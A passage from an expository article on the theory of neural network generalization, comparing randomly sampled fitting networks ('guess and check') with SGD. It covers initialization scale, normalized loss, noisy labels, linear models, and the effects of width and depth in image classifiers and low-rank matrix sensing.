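Networks of this size can compute very complicated functions, so the requirement isn't absurd. But the theorem assumes the teacher gets every label right. The ResNet18 row therefore requires a network one-eighth as wide as ResNet18 that labels ImageNet perfectly, although ResNet18 itself gets about 30% of test images wrong. Buzaglo and colleagues can't check whether such a network exists, and they note that training might fail to find it even if it exists, because narrow networks are much harder to train. The calculation is also rough, since the theorem covers two classes and ImageNet has 1,000.

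In *Simplicity Bias in Overparameterized Machine Learning*, Berchenko (2024) reaches a similar conclusion without a teacher network, and argues that the optimizer affects training but doesn't drive simplicity bias. The main theorem is about guess and check with random trees of logic gates, which compute functions of *n* yes-or-no inputs. The procedure builds large trees at random, making each gate AND or OR with equal probability and connecting each end of the tree to a random input or its negation, and keeps the first tree that fits the data.

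If the smallest tree for the true function has *L* gates, a random tree computes that function with probability at least 1/(4 × (8*n*)^*L*). This probability replaces *q*, and the rest of the proof is much the same. Random sampling finds a simple function early, before it has tried many bad trees that could fit by luck. For a million images of 784 black or white pixels, Berchenko estimates, to an order of magnitude, that the true function could have up to about 350,000 gates. With the constants put back in and a target of 90% accuracy, the limit is closer to 12,000 gates. Almost all functions of 784 inputs need vastly more gates than either number, so this guarantee also depends on the true function being unusually simple.

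According to Pakman and colleagues, both proofs work because simple targets have a large share of the function prior, so few trials are enough to find a fit. This is part of why they treat volume as a consequence of simplicity bias. But simplicity bias can also be too strong. Berchenko shows that in a random ReLU network without offsets, every layer has some chance of setting all signals to zero. With enough layers this almost certainly happens, and the network then gives the same output for every input. This constant function is as simple as possible, but it can't fit a training set that contains two classes.

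### Ordinary weights and noisy labels

Quantization matters because a random draw has to match some of the teacher's parameters exactly. With 32 bits per parameter, log *Q* rises from 1.4 to 22.2, and the worked case needs about 59,000 examples instead of 3,800. With continuous weights, the probability of an exact match is zero.

For continuous weights, Buzaglo and colleagues therefore assume a margin. Each of the teacher's hidden units divides the inputs with a flat boundary, and no training example may lie too close to any of these boundaries. A student unit whose boundary has nearly the same direction then puts every training example on the same side as the teacher's unit does, so an approximate copy of the teacher is enough. They prove this for networks with one hidden layer and a variant of the ReLU. The bound requires more examples when the margin is smaller. On random data with no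 built-in gap between the classes, they measured margins close to the limit of numerical precision, which makes this bound no better than the one for quantized weights. Margins may be wider on real images.

The proof also assumes clean labels. If some training labels are wrong, the teacher no longer fits the training set, so the search doesn't stop when it finds a copy of the teacher. One solution, from Buzaglo and colleagues, is to accept a network whose training error is slightly above the teacher's. *N* then grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. In the worked case, coming within 10 percentage points of the teacher's error would take about 76,000 examples.

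Harel, Hoza and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets*, keep the stricter rule that the network must fit every training label, including the wrong ones. They suppose that each label has an independent probability ε\* of being flipped. As the training set grows, the error of a random fitting network on new, equally noisy labels approaches

2ε\*(1 − ε\*).

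If 10% of labels are flipped, the random fitting network's error on equally noisy test labels is 18%. No classifier can do better than 10%, because that share of the test labels is wrong. Measured against the clean labels, the network errs about 10% of the time, so memorizing the noise lowers accuracy by roughly the noise rate. If the noise can depend on the input, the guarantee is weaker and, for 10% noise, only limits the error to about 28%. Harel and colleagues call this *tempered* overfitting, meaning that the error is worse than the optimum but far better than chance.

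To prove this, Harel and colleagues show that a student can contain a copy of the teacher alongside a second, fairly small subnetwork that memorizes which labels are flipped. Two further layers combine the outputs, and all other units are spare. To fit the memorizing subnetwork, the student needs at least 16 layers, and their width must grow slightly faster than *N*^(3/4), which exceeds 30,000 units for a million examples. The weights are binary, and *N* must grow faster than the fourth power of the number of units in the teacher. They concede that these sizes may be impractical for real datasets.

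### Linear models

Linear classifiers have no hidden units, so they can be used to test whether random fitting models can generalize without spare ones. Theisen, Klusowski and Mahoney (2020), in *Good Classifiers are Abundant in the Interpolating Regime*, sampled linear classifiers at random from those that fit the training data. Each training example rules out the weights on one side of a flat boundary, so they could use a sampling method designed for such constraints, which moves within the remaining region, instead of rejection sampling. This let them use hundreds of training examples.

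With 350 images of the digits 0 and 1, nearly all fitting classifiers had at least 95% test accuracy. On pictures of shirts and trousers, about 60% of fitting classifiers reached 95% and nearly all reached 92%. Theisen and colleagues also added deliberately misleading training points to find a classifier that fit the 350 digits but got almost every test image wrong. But no seriously bad classifier turned up in 10,000 random samples. Chiang and colleagues found the same pattern with poisoned and random networks.

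So random fitting models can generalize on an easy task without depth or spare units. The ease of the task may also explain some of the success of guess and check with neural networks. It can't explain all of it, because random fitting networks did much better than linear models on the digits in Chiang and colleagues' experiments.

Theisen and colleagues also conjectured that almost all fitting classifiers approach the same test error as the number of inputs grows. Chen and El Alaoui (2026), in *How abundant are good interpolators?*, proved this for two standard models of random data when there are few examples per input dimension. However, the shared error can be high. The earlier analysis of random data implicitly assumed that the two classes move further apart as the dimension grows. When Chen and El Alaoui keep the separation fixed, they find that fitting classifiers that generalize well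 are exponentially rare.

In one of their models, the classes are two overlapping clouds of points, and the best possible classifier is 84% accurate when the signal is as strong as the noise. With 300 examples in 3,000 dimensions, their equations give a typical fitting classifier an accuracy of only about 53%. Gradient descent in 3,000 dimensions did significantly better than a typical fitting classifier at every training set size they tried, up to one example per dimension, although they expect the gap to vanish with enough data. A typical fitting classifier is good on the digits but mediocre here, even though the architecture is linear in both cases, because the two datasets differ in how clearly they separate the classes and how many examples they have.

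The guarantees for neural networks and logic trees contain no such comparison. They give an upper bound on the error of guess and check, but no estimate of what gradient descent would achieve with the same examples. Buzaglo and colleagues observe that an optimizer that generalized badly would need a strong bias toward the tiny volume of bad networks. Their theorem doesn't rule out such a bias, or an equally strong one toward networks that are better than typical. Finding out which bias gradient descent has, if either, requires analyzing or running both methods on the same problem.

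## The case that gradient descent adds its own bias

Peleg and Hein ran SGD and guess and check on the same tasks and found that the match Chiang and colleagues had reported between them depends on SGD's starting weights. With LeNet and 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, both methods averaged about 83% test accuracy when the weights started between −1 and 1. With better-scaled starting weights, SGD's accuracy rose to 96.3%, while guess and check stayed near 83%. They conclude that SGD has a helpful bias of its own, at least on small two-class tasks.

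### Why the scale of the weights matters only to SGD

Rescaling a layer of LeNet changes the size of the margin *m* (the correct class's output minus the other's) but not any classification, and guess and check depends only on classifications. Suppose two people run it with the same random numbers, but one divides every weight by five, so the weights range over [−0.2, 0.2] instead of [−1, 1]. They will reject the same draws and end up with networks that classify every image identically.

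This is exact only if the units have no offsets. LeNet has 228 offsets among its 43,746 parameters, so the choice of range could make a small difference. Peleg and Hein got similar test accuracy from guess and check with all four distributions they tried. Two were the ranges above, and the others were versions of *Kaiming initialization*, a standard method that gives smaller weights to units with more inputs so that signals stay roughly the same size as they pass through the network.

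SGD depends on more than the classifications. When it takes a step on a single training example, it changes each weight *w* by

learning rate × 1/(1 + e^*m*) × ∂*m*/∂*w*.

The factor 1/(1 + e^*m*) is the steepness of the loss. It is close to 1 when the network misclassifies the example by a wide margin, 1/2 when the margin is zero, and close to 0 when the network classifies the example correctly by a wide margin. The last factor is the rate at which the margin changes with the weight. Rescaling a layer changes both factors, so gradient descent can take very different steps from two networks that classify every image identically.

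### How large starting weights stall training

LeNet has five layers of weights. Leaving the offsets aside, going from [−0.2, 0.2] to [−1, 1] multiplies every margin by 5⁵, or 3,125.

If a network with small weights gets a training image right by a margin of 0.01, the steepness of the loss is 0.4975, and SGD still changes the weights in response to that image. Making the weights five times as large raises the margin to 31.25 and cuts the steepness to about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. The last factor in the formula grows by only 5⁴, or 625, so the step on this image is about 30 billion times smaller.

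If the network instead gets the image wrong by the same margin, the steepness roughly doubles and the last factor is again 625 times as large, so the step is about 1,240 times bigger. SGD therefore makes very large changes while any training image is on the wrong side of the boundary, and almost none once they are all on the right side.

Peleg and Hein recorded the size of the gradient during training. When the starting weights were drawn from [−1, 1], the gradient became tiny as soon as the network fit the data, and SGD effectively stopped. With better-scaled starting weights, SGD kept going. *Deconstructing the Goldilocks Zone of Neural Network Initialization* (2024) also connects confident outputs and a low initial loss with a vanishing gradient.

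Stopping at that point hurts generalization because a network that has only just fit the data can still widen its margins. Chiang and colleagues had found that, among networks that fit the data, those with lower normalized loss generalize better. Peleg and Hein argue that Chiang and colleagues' experiment compared guess and check with a version of SGD that had in effect stopped early.

### The comparison with better starting weights

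For the main comparison, Peleg and Hein collected 2,000 fitting LeNets from each method for each choice of starting weights. They used the same training set of eight 0s and eight 7s for every network and tested each one on all 2,008 test images of those digits. SGD made 60 passes through the training set in batches of two, or 480 steps, at a fixed learning rate. They didn't add altered copies of the training images, penalize large weights, or use other common aids to generalization, so these can't explain SGD's results.

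With weights drawn from [−1, 1], SGD averaged about 329 mistakes on the test images (83.6% accuracy) and guess and check averaged about 345 (82.8%). When SGD started from better-scaled weights, it averaged only about 74 mistakes.

The same pattern appeared with 4 and 32 training images, with the digits 3 and 5, which are harder to tell apart, and with CIFAR-10 photographs of birds and ships or deer and trucks. In each case, better-scaled weights helped SGD considerably but made little difference to guess and check.

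The two SGD results also give direct evidence, without guess and check, that the training process influences which fitting network comes out. Both use the same architecture and training images. They also start from almost the same function prior, because changing the scale of the weights hardly changes which classifications a random network makes. Yet their averages differ by 12.7 points, and that difference must come from what SGD does after the initial weights are drawn.

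It also means that SGD doesn't have one fixed bias. With badly scaled weights, most of its advantage over guess and check disappears.

### What makes the comparison fair

Peleg and Hein improved the conditions only for SGD, and a defender of the volume hypothesis could object to this. But a change of scale would not have helped guess and check. They also didn't have to search for an unusual setting that favored SGD. Kaiming initialization is ordinary practice, and shrinking the original range to [−0.2, 0.2] worked too.

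Chiang and colleagues wanted to know whether the success of ordinary training depends on gradient descent. To answer that, they needed to compare the control with SGD as people normally use it. Matching a stalled version of SGD doesn't show how much SGD adds when it works properly.

Peleg and Hein's result is about random weights of the kinds that people normally use to start training. They tried both uniform and bell-curve weights and saw no major difference, but they didn't search for the best weight prior. A distribution that differs from these in more than scale could change the function prior and make guess and check better.

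Pakman and colleagues found a gap in a different setting, where every weight in the final networks is either −1 or 1, so the scale of the weights can't vary. They used 30 images of all ten digits, so chance is 10%. In their smallest network, the most common test accuracy among random fitting networks was 28.5%, while SGD averaged 55.9%. Gradient descent on the whole training set at once, which has no noise from small batches, averaged 58.7%, so that noise isn't necessary for the advantage here. They trained with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each weight, so some of the advantage could be specific to Adam.

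### Why the choice of normalized loss matters

Peleg and Hein also object to how Chiang and colleagues measured loss when comparing networks of different widths. Ideally, both groups would divide *m* by the network's *Lipschitz constant*, the fastest rate at which *m* can change as the image changes.

The exact constant is hard to calculate, so Chiang and colleagues divide by the product of the layer norms instead. Peleg and Hein divide by the steepest slope that they find at any training or test image *z*, which gives an image *x* the normalized margin

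*m*(*x*) / max ‖∇*m*(*z*)‖.

The product of norms is never smaller than the true constant, but it can be far too large. The steepest measured slope can be too small, because the network may be steeper somewhere between the images, so dividing by it doesn't guarantee a minimum distance to the boundary. Measuring the slope also requires the test images, though not their labels. Peleg and Hein nevertheless consider the measured slope the more accurate estimate.

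An artificial example shows why the product of norms is a problem when comparing networks of different widths. Suppose that each of five layers passes *k* signals through unchanged. The true constant is 1, whatever *k* is. But each layer's norm is the square root of *k*, so the product is 3,125 for 25 signals and 100,000 for 100 signals. Making the network four times as wide shrinks its normalized margin by a factor of 32, though the network is no more sensitive. The wide network would need a true margin 32 times as large to fall in the same loss bin as the narrow one.

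The way loss is measured can reverse a conclusion about width. Suppose narrow and wide networks are equally good. In each group, a third have 70% test accuracy, a third 80% and a third 90%, so both groups average 80%, and better networks have lower loss. The middle loss bin contains the narrow networks with 80% accuracy. If the measure exaggerates the loss of wide networks, the same bin contains the wide networks with 90%, and width seems to help. If a different measure gives wide networks slightly lower losses than narrow ones, the bin may contain the wide networks with 70%, and width seems to hurt.

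Peleg and Hein found such a reversal in their random fitting networks. Test accuracy rose with width within a fixed bin of the original normalized loss, as Chiang and colleagues had reported, but fell within a fixed bin of the new one. Some bins contained no networks at some widths, which made the comparison harder still. The reversal shows that we can't tell from a comparison within bins whether width helps guess and check unless we first settle how to compare losses across architectures, though it doesn't prove that the new measure is right. Peleg and Hein therefore base their main findings on average test accuracy, which doesn't require normalization.

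This objection doesn't affect the comparison between SGD and guess and check on a single LeNet, where Peleg and Hein got the same pattern of results with either measure. But the starting weights do undermine that comparison.

### Starting SGD from random fitting networks

SGD might do better than guess and check because, while it is still learning to classify the training images, it moves toward a part of weight space where good networks are common. Peleg and Hein tested whether that early phase is necessary by starting SGD from 500 random networks that already fit the training images, with weights from a Kaiming distribution.

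These networks already classified all 16 training images correctly, so SGD only had to lower the loss further. SGD raised their average test accuracy from 82.5% to 95%, and almost every network improved. The final networks had about the same spread of losses and accuracies as networks that SGD had trained from ordinary starting weights.

So most of SGD's gain can arise after a network has fit the data. This also supports the explanation for the original match, because SGD loses this later phase when it starts from [−1, 1].

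Peleg and Hein infer that functions that generalize as well as SGD's take up only a small part of the fitting volume. The random fitting networks' average test accuracy of about 83% wouldn't prove this by itself, because half of them could have 96% accuracy and the other half about 70%. But SGD improved almost all of the 500 networks, and it would have had little room to improve half of them if they were already as good as its usual result. Very good networks are therefore probably a minority, though the experiment doesn't give their exact share.

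How damaging this is to the volume hypothesis depends on whether "generalize well" means doing clearly better than chance, which random fitting networks usually manage on this task, or doing as well as SGD, which they usually don't. The size of SGD's contribution also depends on how you measure it. The random networks already had 32.5 of the 45 points between chance and the final 95% (72%) before SGD changed them, but SGD then removed 71% of their remaining errors.

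### Does lower loss explain the gain?

Because Chiang and colleagues compared SGD with guess and check at the same normalized loss, defenders of the volume view can reply that SGD's extra accuracy might come entirely from reaching lower losses. The architecture would then determine how well networks generalize at each loss.

To make this precise, divide the networks into loss bins. For each bin, let *s* and *g* be the shares of SGD networks and random fitting networks that fall into it, and let *S* and *G* be their average test accuracies. The difference between the two overall averages is then

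the sum over bins of (*s* − *g*) × *G*, plus the sum over bins of *s* × (*S* − *G*).

The first sum is the gain from reaching better bins. The second is the gain from finding better networks within the same bin. If the volume view is right, the second sum should be about zero.

The available data aren't enough to tell whether gradient descent adds its own bias in fully trained networks. Peleg and Hein say the methods reach such different losses that comparing them within bins is essentially impossible. In the lowest-loss bins, where well-trained SGD networks end up, there are too few random networks that fit the data to measure *G*, so one would have to guess it from the trend at higher losses.

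They did, however, test SGD after only one pass through the training set, or eight steps with 16 images in batches of two, starting from Kaiming weights. The spread of normalized losses was then comparable to that of guess and check, so the first sum should be small. SGD was still more accurate, both on average and within loss bins. The second sum is therefore positive for these networks, and lower loss can't fully explain SGD's higher accuracy.

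SGD started from weights in [−1, 1] also reaches losses comparable to guess and check's, but it is hardly more accurate. So networks with similar normalized losses can differ in test accuracy depending on how SGD found them. Something besides the loss matters for generalization, and it depends on the starting weights and the path of training.

This is the most direct evidence against the reply, but it covers only one easy pair of digits with 16 training images. Losses still vary somewhat within a bin, so a small part of SGD's advantage there could come from its networks having slightly lower losses. The early runs also last only eight steps, while full training lasts 480. They show that SGD can find better networks at the same loss, but not how much of the 13.5-point gap after full training comes from that and how much comes from lower loss.

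### Is a preference for low loss an optimizer bias?

Even if lower loss explained most of the gap, SGD's tendency to find lower-loss solutions would still be an optimizer bias, because ordinary guess and check has no such tendency.

This can fairly be called a bias, even though SGD is meant to lower the loss, because SGD minimizes the ordinary loss rather than the normalized one. Once a network fits the data, larger weights alone are enough to lower the ordinary loss further. The lower normalized losses that Peleg and Hein measured mean that SGD also found wider margins relative to the network's sensitivity, which lowering the ordinary loss does not require.

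Gradient descent shows the same tendency in simpler models. Peleg and Hein cite a proof by Soudry and colleagues that when flat boundaries can separate the data, gradient descent converges to the one with the widest margin, even though many others may fit the data perfectly. Researchers usually treat this as an example of optimizer bias. SGD seems to behave similarly in LeNet, though the proof doesn't cover LeNet.

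The architecture still explains part of the generalization, because networks with low normalized loss also generalize better among randomly sampled networks that fit the training data. If low-loss networks in an architecture generalized no better than others, a training method that preferred low loss would not improve generalization.

The comparison also doesn't identify which feature of SGD is responsible. Chiang and colleagues' local searches keep lowering the loss without gradients, and they might have much the same bias. Peleg and Hein's experiments show that SGD adds a bias beyond that of random sampling, but they don't show that only gradients could add it.

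The plain average is the right test of the claim that randomly sampled networks that fit the training data generalize as well as networks trained by gradient descent, because it includes the effect of the two methods reaching different losses. On Peleg and Hein's tasks, the claim fails this test when SGD starts from suitable weights.

### What the volume side has answered

Chiang and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply. Chiang's doctoral dissertation, *Reliability of Machine Learning Models in the Real World* (2023), attributed generalization "almost entirely" to the architecture rather than the optimizer, but it predates Peleg and Hein's paper. Chiang and colleagues also listed why lower-loss solutions generalize better as an open question. An answer might explain what SGD gains by continuing after it has fit the data, which could help separate the two kinds of bias.

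A stronger reply would require random networks with losses as low as SGD's. One way to get them is guess and check with a strict loss threshold. *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (2025) did this with deep linear networks, which have several layers but no ReLUs, and collected 1,000 random networks with a training loss below 0.01. It used guess and check rather than SGD because SGD might favor particular parts of the fitting region.

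With LeNet, the search would be slow and the threshold would have to apply to the normalized loss. If the resulting networks averaged about 96% on the 0s and 7s, volume at a given loss would explain most of fully trained SGD's accuracy on those digits. If they averaged much less, SGD would be finding better networks than the search even at very low loss, as it already does after its first eight steps.

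## What width and depth do to each method

In Peleg and Hein's experiments on small image tasks, width helped SGD but made almost no difference to guess and check, while depth hurt guess and check and often hurt SGD. Proofs for a much simpler kind of network show that guess and check gets worse with width and better with depth. These results don't contradict the experiments, because they concern a different problem.

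### Widening an image classifier

Peleg and Hein shrank all of LeNet's layers in proportion, down to a sixth of their normal width, and also tried a version with even smaller final layers. For the digits, this cut the network from 43,746 parameters to 269. They did the same with a small ResNet and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a network in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer.

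The tasks were pairs of classes, such as the digits 0 and 7 or photographs of birds and ships, with up to 32 training images for digits and 24 for photographs. Even the smallest LeNet could fit any training set of that size. Each method produced 100 networks that fit the training images for each architecture and training set size, and the experiment was repeated with four different sets of training images.

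SGD's test accuracy rose with width in all three architectures. Guess and check's accuracy stayed about the same, except that LeNet improved slightly on photographs as width increased to a third of normal. On the digits, the whole spread of test accuracies among randomly sampled LeNets that fit the training data, not just the average, was about the same for the narrowest network as for the widest.

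The chance that a random network fits the training data also barely changed, so guess and check needs about as many draws for a LeNet with 43,746 parameters as for one with a few hundred.

Chiang and colleagues reported that guess and check improves with width within loss bins, but the plain averages show almost none of that improvement. Part of the original argument still holds, because random LeNets that fit the training data don't get worse with width, even with about 160 times as many parameters. They would get worse if widening mainly added networks that fit the training data but fail on other data.

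As the networks got wider, SGD's solutions improved and their margins grew strongly, while the margins of randomly sampled networks that fit the training data grew only slightly. Peleg and Hein therefore attribute the benefit of width to the optimizer. Width is still a property of the architecture, so it would be more exact to say that SGD uses the extra units in a way that random sampling doesn't.

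Good weights exist in the narrow networks, but SGD doesn't find them when it has few images. To check this, Peleg and Hein trained the narrowest networks on 400 images instead of a few dozen. The networks still fit every training image, and they generalized well. Peleg and Hein ask whether a different optimizer could find good weights from few images. If so, the trend toward larger networks might partly reflect the limits of current optimizers.

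### Deepening it

For the depth experiments, Peleg and Hein started with LeNet at a third of its normal width and repeatedly removed the largest remaining layer. The deepest version had two convolutional layers, which apply the same filters across the image, and three fully connected layers. The shallowest had one of each. For the digits, the networks had between 198 and 4,753 parameters.

Guess and check got worse with depth in LeNet, the MLP and the ResNet. SGD either got worse too or stayed level, depending on the network and the task. With LeNet, SGD kept its accuracy at greater depth on the easy digits 0 and 7, but on harder pairs it lost accuracy much as guess and check did. Deeper random networks also fit the training data less often, and with both methods, the networks that did fit it had smaller margins as depth increased.

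Both methods tend to generalize worse as depth increases, so Peleg and Hein attribute the harm to the architecture. The deeper networks' extra parameters are unlikely to be the cause, since widening LeNet also adds parameters and didn't hurt guess and check. However, the networks differ in more than depth, because removing layers also changes the mix of convolutional and fully connected layers. The results for 0 and 7, where only guess and check gets worse, also complicate the attribution. If the architecture is responsible, SGD must somehow offset the harm, and Peleg and Hein suggest that a bias toward simpler solutions lets it do so.

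Peleg and Hein don't claim that depth is harmful in general. Deep networks often do very well when they have enough data, and they suspect that deep random fitting networks would too, but guess and check is too slow to test this. They did repeat the experiments with 128 images of 0 and 7 and found the same trends for width and depth. Guessing all 128 labels by coin flip would take about 3 × 10³⁸ tries, so the test was possible only because random networks fit this pair far more often than coin flips would. This is also an easy pair. Pakman and colleagues find that the advantage of gradient-based training generally shrinks as the training set grows.

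### A problem simple enough for proofs

In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues prove how width and depth affect guess and check in *low-rank matrix sensing*. The task is to recover a hidden matrix (a grid of numbers) from fewer measurements than it has entries.

Suppose the first row of a matrix is 1 and 2, and the second row is 3 and an unknown number. The unknown number could be anything. But if the matrix has *rank one*, every row is a multiple of the same row, so the second row must be three times the first, and the missing number is 6. A rank-two matrix is a sum of two rank-one matrices, and so on. When the rank is low, a few measurements can determine the whole matrix, but only for a learner biased toward low-rank matrices.

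A measurement uses a second grid, made up of coefficients. It multiplies each entry of the hidden matrix by the coefficient in the same place and adds up the results:

*y* = ⟨*A*, *W*\*⟩,

where *W*\* is the hidden matrix, *A* is the grid of coefficients and *y* is the measurement. Reading off one entry is the special case in which one coefficient is 1 and the rest are 0.

This is a learning problem with the grids as inputs and the measurements as their labels. A matrix that fits the training measurements exactly also gets every combination of them right, so Alexander and colleagues test only on grids that are *orthogonal* to the training grids, meaning that multiplying matching coefficients and adding the products gives zero. In the small example, the three known entries are the training data and the missing entry is the test.

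The network is a *matrix factorization*. Instead of choosing a matrix *W* directly, the learner chooses several matrices and multiplies them:

*W* = *W*_d × … × *W*₂ × *W*₁.

Each factor is a layer of weights, so the number of factors *d* is the depth. The width *k* is the size of the hidden layers. For a 5 by 5 matrix and a depth of two, *W*₂ has 5 rows and *k* columns, and *W*₁ has *k* rows and 5 columns. The network is linear, though Alexander and colleagues also consider versions that apply an activation function such as tanh between layers.

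The width is assumed to be at least the smaller dimension of the matrix, so a linear factorization can produce a matrix of any rank. Any preference for low rank must therefore come from the weight prior or the optimizer.

### Why width ruins guess and check here

The first theorem of Alexander and colleagues concerns factorizations of fixed depth and increasing width. Guess and check draws the weights from a symmetric distribution and accepts a draw if its average squared error on the training measurements is below a fixed tolerance. As the width grows, an accepted draw's chance of generalizing approaches that of a draw made without checking the training data.

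The reason is easiest to see at depth two without an activation function. Each entry of *W* is then a sum of *k* products, one for each unit in the middle layer. If *k* were 1, *W* would have rank one, and three entries of a 2 by 2 matrix would determine the fourth. Width removes this kind of connection between entries, although the theorem doesn't cover a factorization this narrow.

As *k* grows, each entry becomes the sum of many small, independent terms, so its distribution approaches a Gaussian, or bell curve. Two entries in the same row share their weights from *W*₂ but multiply them by different weights from *W*₁. The weights from *W*₁ are equally likely to be positive or negative, so the entries are uncorrelated. In the limit of infinite *k*, the entries are independent, and drawing weights from the prior is equivalent to filling the grid with separate random numbers.

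When all the entries are independent Gaussians with equal variance, the results of orthogonal measurements are independent. In the small example, guess and check would find matrices whose first three entries were close to 1, 2 and 3. The fourth entry would be random and independent of the other three, centered on 0 rather than 6.

For Gaussian weights, Alexander and colleagues also limit how much better than chance guess and check can be at a finite width. Its probability of generalizing exceeds that of a single random draw by at most

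(2*c*/√*k*) / (*P* − *c*/√*k*),

which shrinks in proportion to 1/√*k* once *k* is large. Here *P* is the probability that a matrix of independent Gaussians fits the training measurements, and *c* is a constant that the theorem doesn't specify.

The formula applies only when √*k* is larger than *c*/*P*, and *P* is usually tiny. If *c* were 1 and one matrix in a million fit, the width would have to exceed a trillion. So the theorem establishes what happens once the width is large enough, but we can't use it to work out how wide an actual factorization must be.

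It also holds the tolerance fixed while the width grows, so at any particular width, a strict enough tolerance might still make guess and check generalize. Alexander and colleagues have a second proof that removes this gap, but only under much stronger assumptions.

### Gradient descent on the same problem

To complete the comparison, Alexander and colleagues use a theorem by Soltanolkotabi, Stöger and Xie (2023) about linear factorizations of depth two. It assumes that the measurements have a *restricted isometry property*, which means that the total size of the measurements of any low-rank matrix roughly matches the size of the matrix. Random measurements usually have this property if there are enough of them.

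Under this assumption, gradient descent with small steps and very small starting weights reaches a low test loss after a suitable number of steps, with a probability of failure that falls exponentially with width. In a wide enough factorization, gradient descent therefore recovers the hidden matrix almost exactly, while guess and check does no better than chance. According to Alexander and colleagues, this is the first proof in a canonical case that guess and check is inferior to gradient descent.

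The small starting weights help explain why gradient descent succeeds. Near zero, each component of the product grows at a rate that depends on its current size and the strength of its signal in the measurements. By the time the weights for a strong component have grown a thousandfold, the weights for a component with a tenth of the signal have only doubled. The strongest component becomes large while the others are still negligible, so the product has a low rank.

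The starting weights in this theorem are very small. Their variance must shrink at least as fast as *k* to the power −13.5, which at a width of 100 means about 10⁻²⁷, up to a constant. Guess and check couldn't use this distribution, because almost every product would be far too small to match the hidden matrix. The theorem therefore compares gradient descent from starting weights that suit it with guess and check from more ordinary random weights. This is a reasonable comparison of two learning methods, but the bias toward low rank comes from gradient descent and its starting weights together.

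### Why depth rescues it

A random matrix stretches some directions more than others. As we multiply more random matrices together, the direction stretched most overall increasingly dominates, and the product approaches rank one.

For Gaussian matrices, a standard formula gives how fast this happens. At a width of 5, the ratio of the largest stretch to the second largest grows in the long run by about 15% per layer, reaching about 4 after 10 layers and more than 1,000 after 50. At a width of 100, it grows by only about 0.5% per layer and would take about 900 layers to reach 100, compared with 33 layers at a width of 5. A network must therefore be deep relative to its width for this effect to matter.

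The second theorem of Alexander and colleagues uses this effect. It assumes a linear network, Gaussian weights and a hidden matrix of rank one. The hidden matrix must also have a norm of one, meaning that its squared entries sum to one, and the weight prior rescales every random product to have this norm too. The measurements need the restricted isometry property for matrices of rank two or less. The proof then has three main steps:

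1. A random product of *d* matrices is very close to some rank-one matrix, except with a probability of order 1/*d*.
2. The difference between two rank-one matrices has rank two at most, so the measurements can't hide a large difference. A nearly rank-one product that fits them must be close to the hidden matrix. The probability of drawing a product that fits but generalizes badly is therefore of order 1/*d*.
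3. The probability of drawing a product that fits stays above some fixed level as the depth grows. Dividing the second probability by this one gives the share of fitting products that generalize badly, which is also of order 1/*d*.

"Badly" here means with a test loss above a fixed multiple of the training tolerance. In the small example, a very deep factorization would almost always produce matrices close to rank one. So if the first three entries were close to 1, 2 and 3, the fourth would be close to 6, with all four numbers rescaled to give the matrix a norm of one.

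Because of the third step, the guarantee may require enormous depth. If one draw in a million fits, bad fits must be rarer than one draw in ten million for guess and check to succeed 90% of the time. As with the first theorem, the constants are unspecified, and they also depend on the width.

### Trying it on small matrices

Alexander and colleagues tested both predictions on 5 by 5 matrices of rank one, with 15 random measurements. Nine numbers are enough to specify such a matrix, so a learner that prefers rank one has plenty of data. Without that preference, a learner must still guess ten of the 25 dimensions.

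In the width experiments, the depth was two and each trial of guess and check used 100 million draws. In the depth experiments, the width was five, the depth ranged from two to ten, and each trial used a billion draws. The reported results are the median test loss over eight trials for each setting.

With both linear and tanh networks, guess and check got worse as width increased, until it did no better than random draws that ignored the data. Gradient descent did well at every width. Guess and check improved with depth and approached gradient descent's performance. The same trends appeared when the weights were drawn from a uniform distribution, when the hidden matrices had rank two (with 22 measurements), and when each measurement revealed a single entry.

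They also appeared with Leaky ReLU, which the theorems don't cover. Leaky ReLU multiplies negative signals by 0.2 instead of setting them to zero. Gradient descent did less well with it in the width experiments. Alexander and colleagues left out the ordinary ReLU because it set so many entries to zero that guess and check needed too many draws.

The tolerance in the width experiments was loose. A matrix of zeros would have an average squared error of about 1/25, or 0.04, on these measurements, and guess and check accepted any error below 0.02. So the experiments show how width affects rough fits, and guess and check might generalize better at moderate widths with a stricter tolerance. The main depth experiments used a much stricter tolerance of 0.0035.

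### Why wide image classifiers don't fall to chance

Fitting some examples helps a network with others only if its outputs on the two sets are related. In matrix sensing, Alexander and colleagues choose inputs and activation functions that remove this relationship.

Each column of *W* is the output of a network whose input has a 1 in one place and 0 everywhere else. Two different inputs of this kind are orthogonal, and in the first layer they use entirely separate weights. The theorem also requires an *odd* activation function, one for which flipping the sign of the input flips the sign of the output. Tanh is odd, and so is having no activation function at all. With symmetric weights, the average output σ(*z*) of an odd function is zero. For two different inputs with signals *z* and *z*′ in the first layer,

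average of σ(*z*) × σ(*z*′) = average of σ(*z*) × average of σ(*z*′) = 0.

In a very wide network, the same thing happens at every later layer, and the final outputs are independent.

ReLU isn't an odd function, because its output is never negative. In a wide network with a single hidden layer of ReLUs, the outputs for two orthogonal inputs have a correlation of 1/π, or about 0.32. This correlation wouldn't help much with matrix sensing, because it would be the same for every pair of columns and so wouldn't show which columns were alike.

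Images give more useful correlations, because two pictures of a 0 share many bright pixels. In a wide linear network, the correlation between the outputs for two images equals their cosine similarity, a measure of overlap that is 0 for orthogonal images and 1 for images that differ only in brightness. If two images have a similarity of, say, 0.6, a random network gives them the same label about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for orthogonal images. So a random network that labels one 0 correctly is more likely to label similar 0s correctly too, however wide it is.

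This may also explain why Peleg and Hein found so little change with width. The first theorem of Alexander and colleagues relies on Hanin's result that the function prior of a fully connected network approaches a fixed limit as the network gets wider. Once a network is close to that limit, further widening hardly changes what guess and check returns. Accuracy levels off above chance if the limiting prior suits the task, but falls to chance if the prior makes outputs on test inputs unrelated to the training data. Hanin's result, as used here, doesn't cover LeNet's convolutional layers, so for LeNet this explanation is only plausible. The guarantee from Buzaglo and colleagues weakens as the student widens, but it is only an upper bound on the error, so it is also compatible with the flat accuracy.

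Width increases gradient descent's advantage in both image classification and matrix sensing. On images, SGD improves with width while guess and check stays level. In matrix sensing, gradient descent does well at every width while guess and check gets worse. The theorem shows that guess and check fails to match gradient descent in some wide networks, but it doesn't imply that wide image classifiers found by guess and check will do no better than chance.

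### Whether the results on depth conflict

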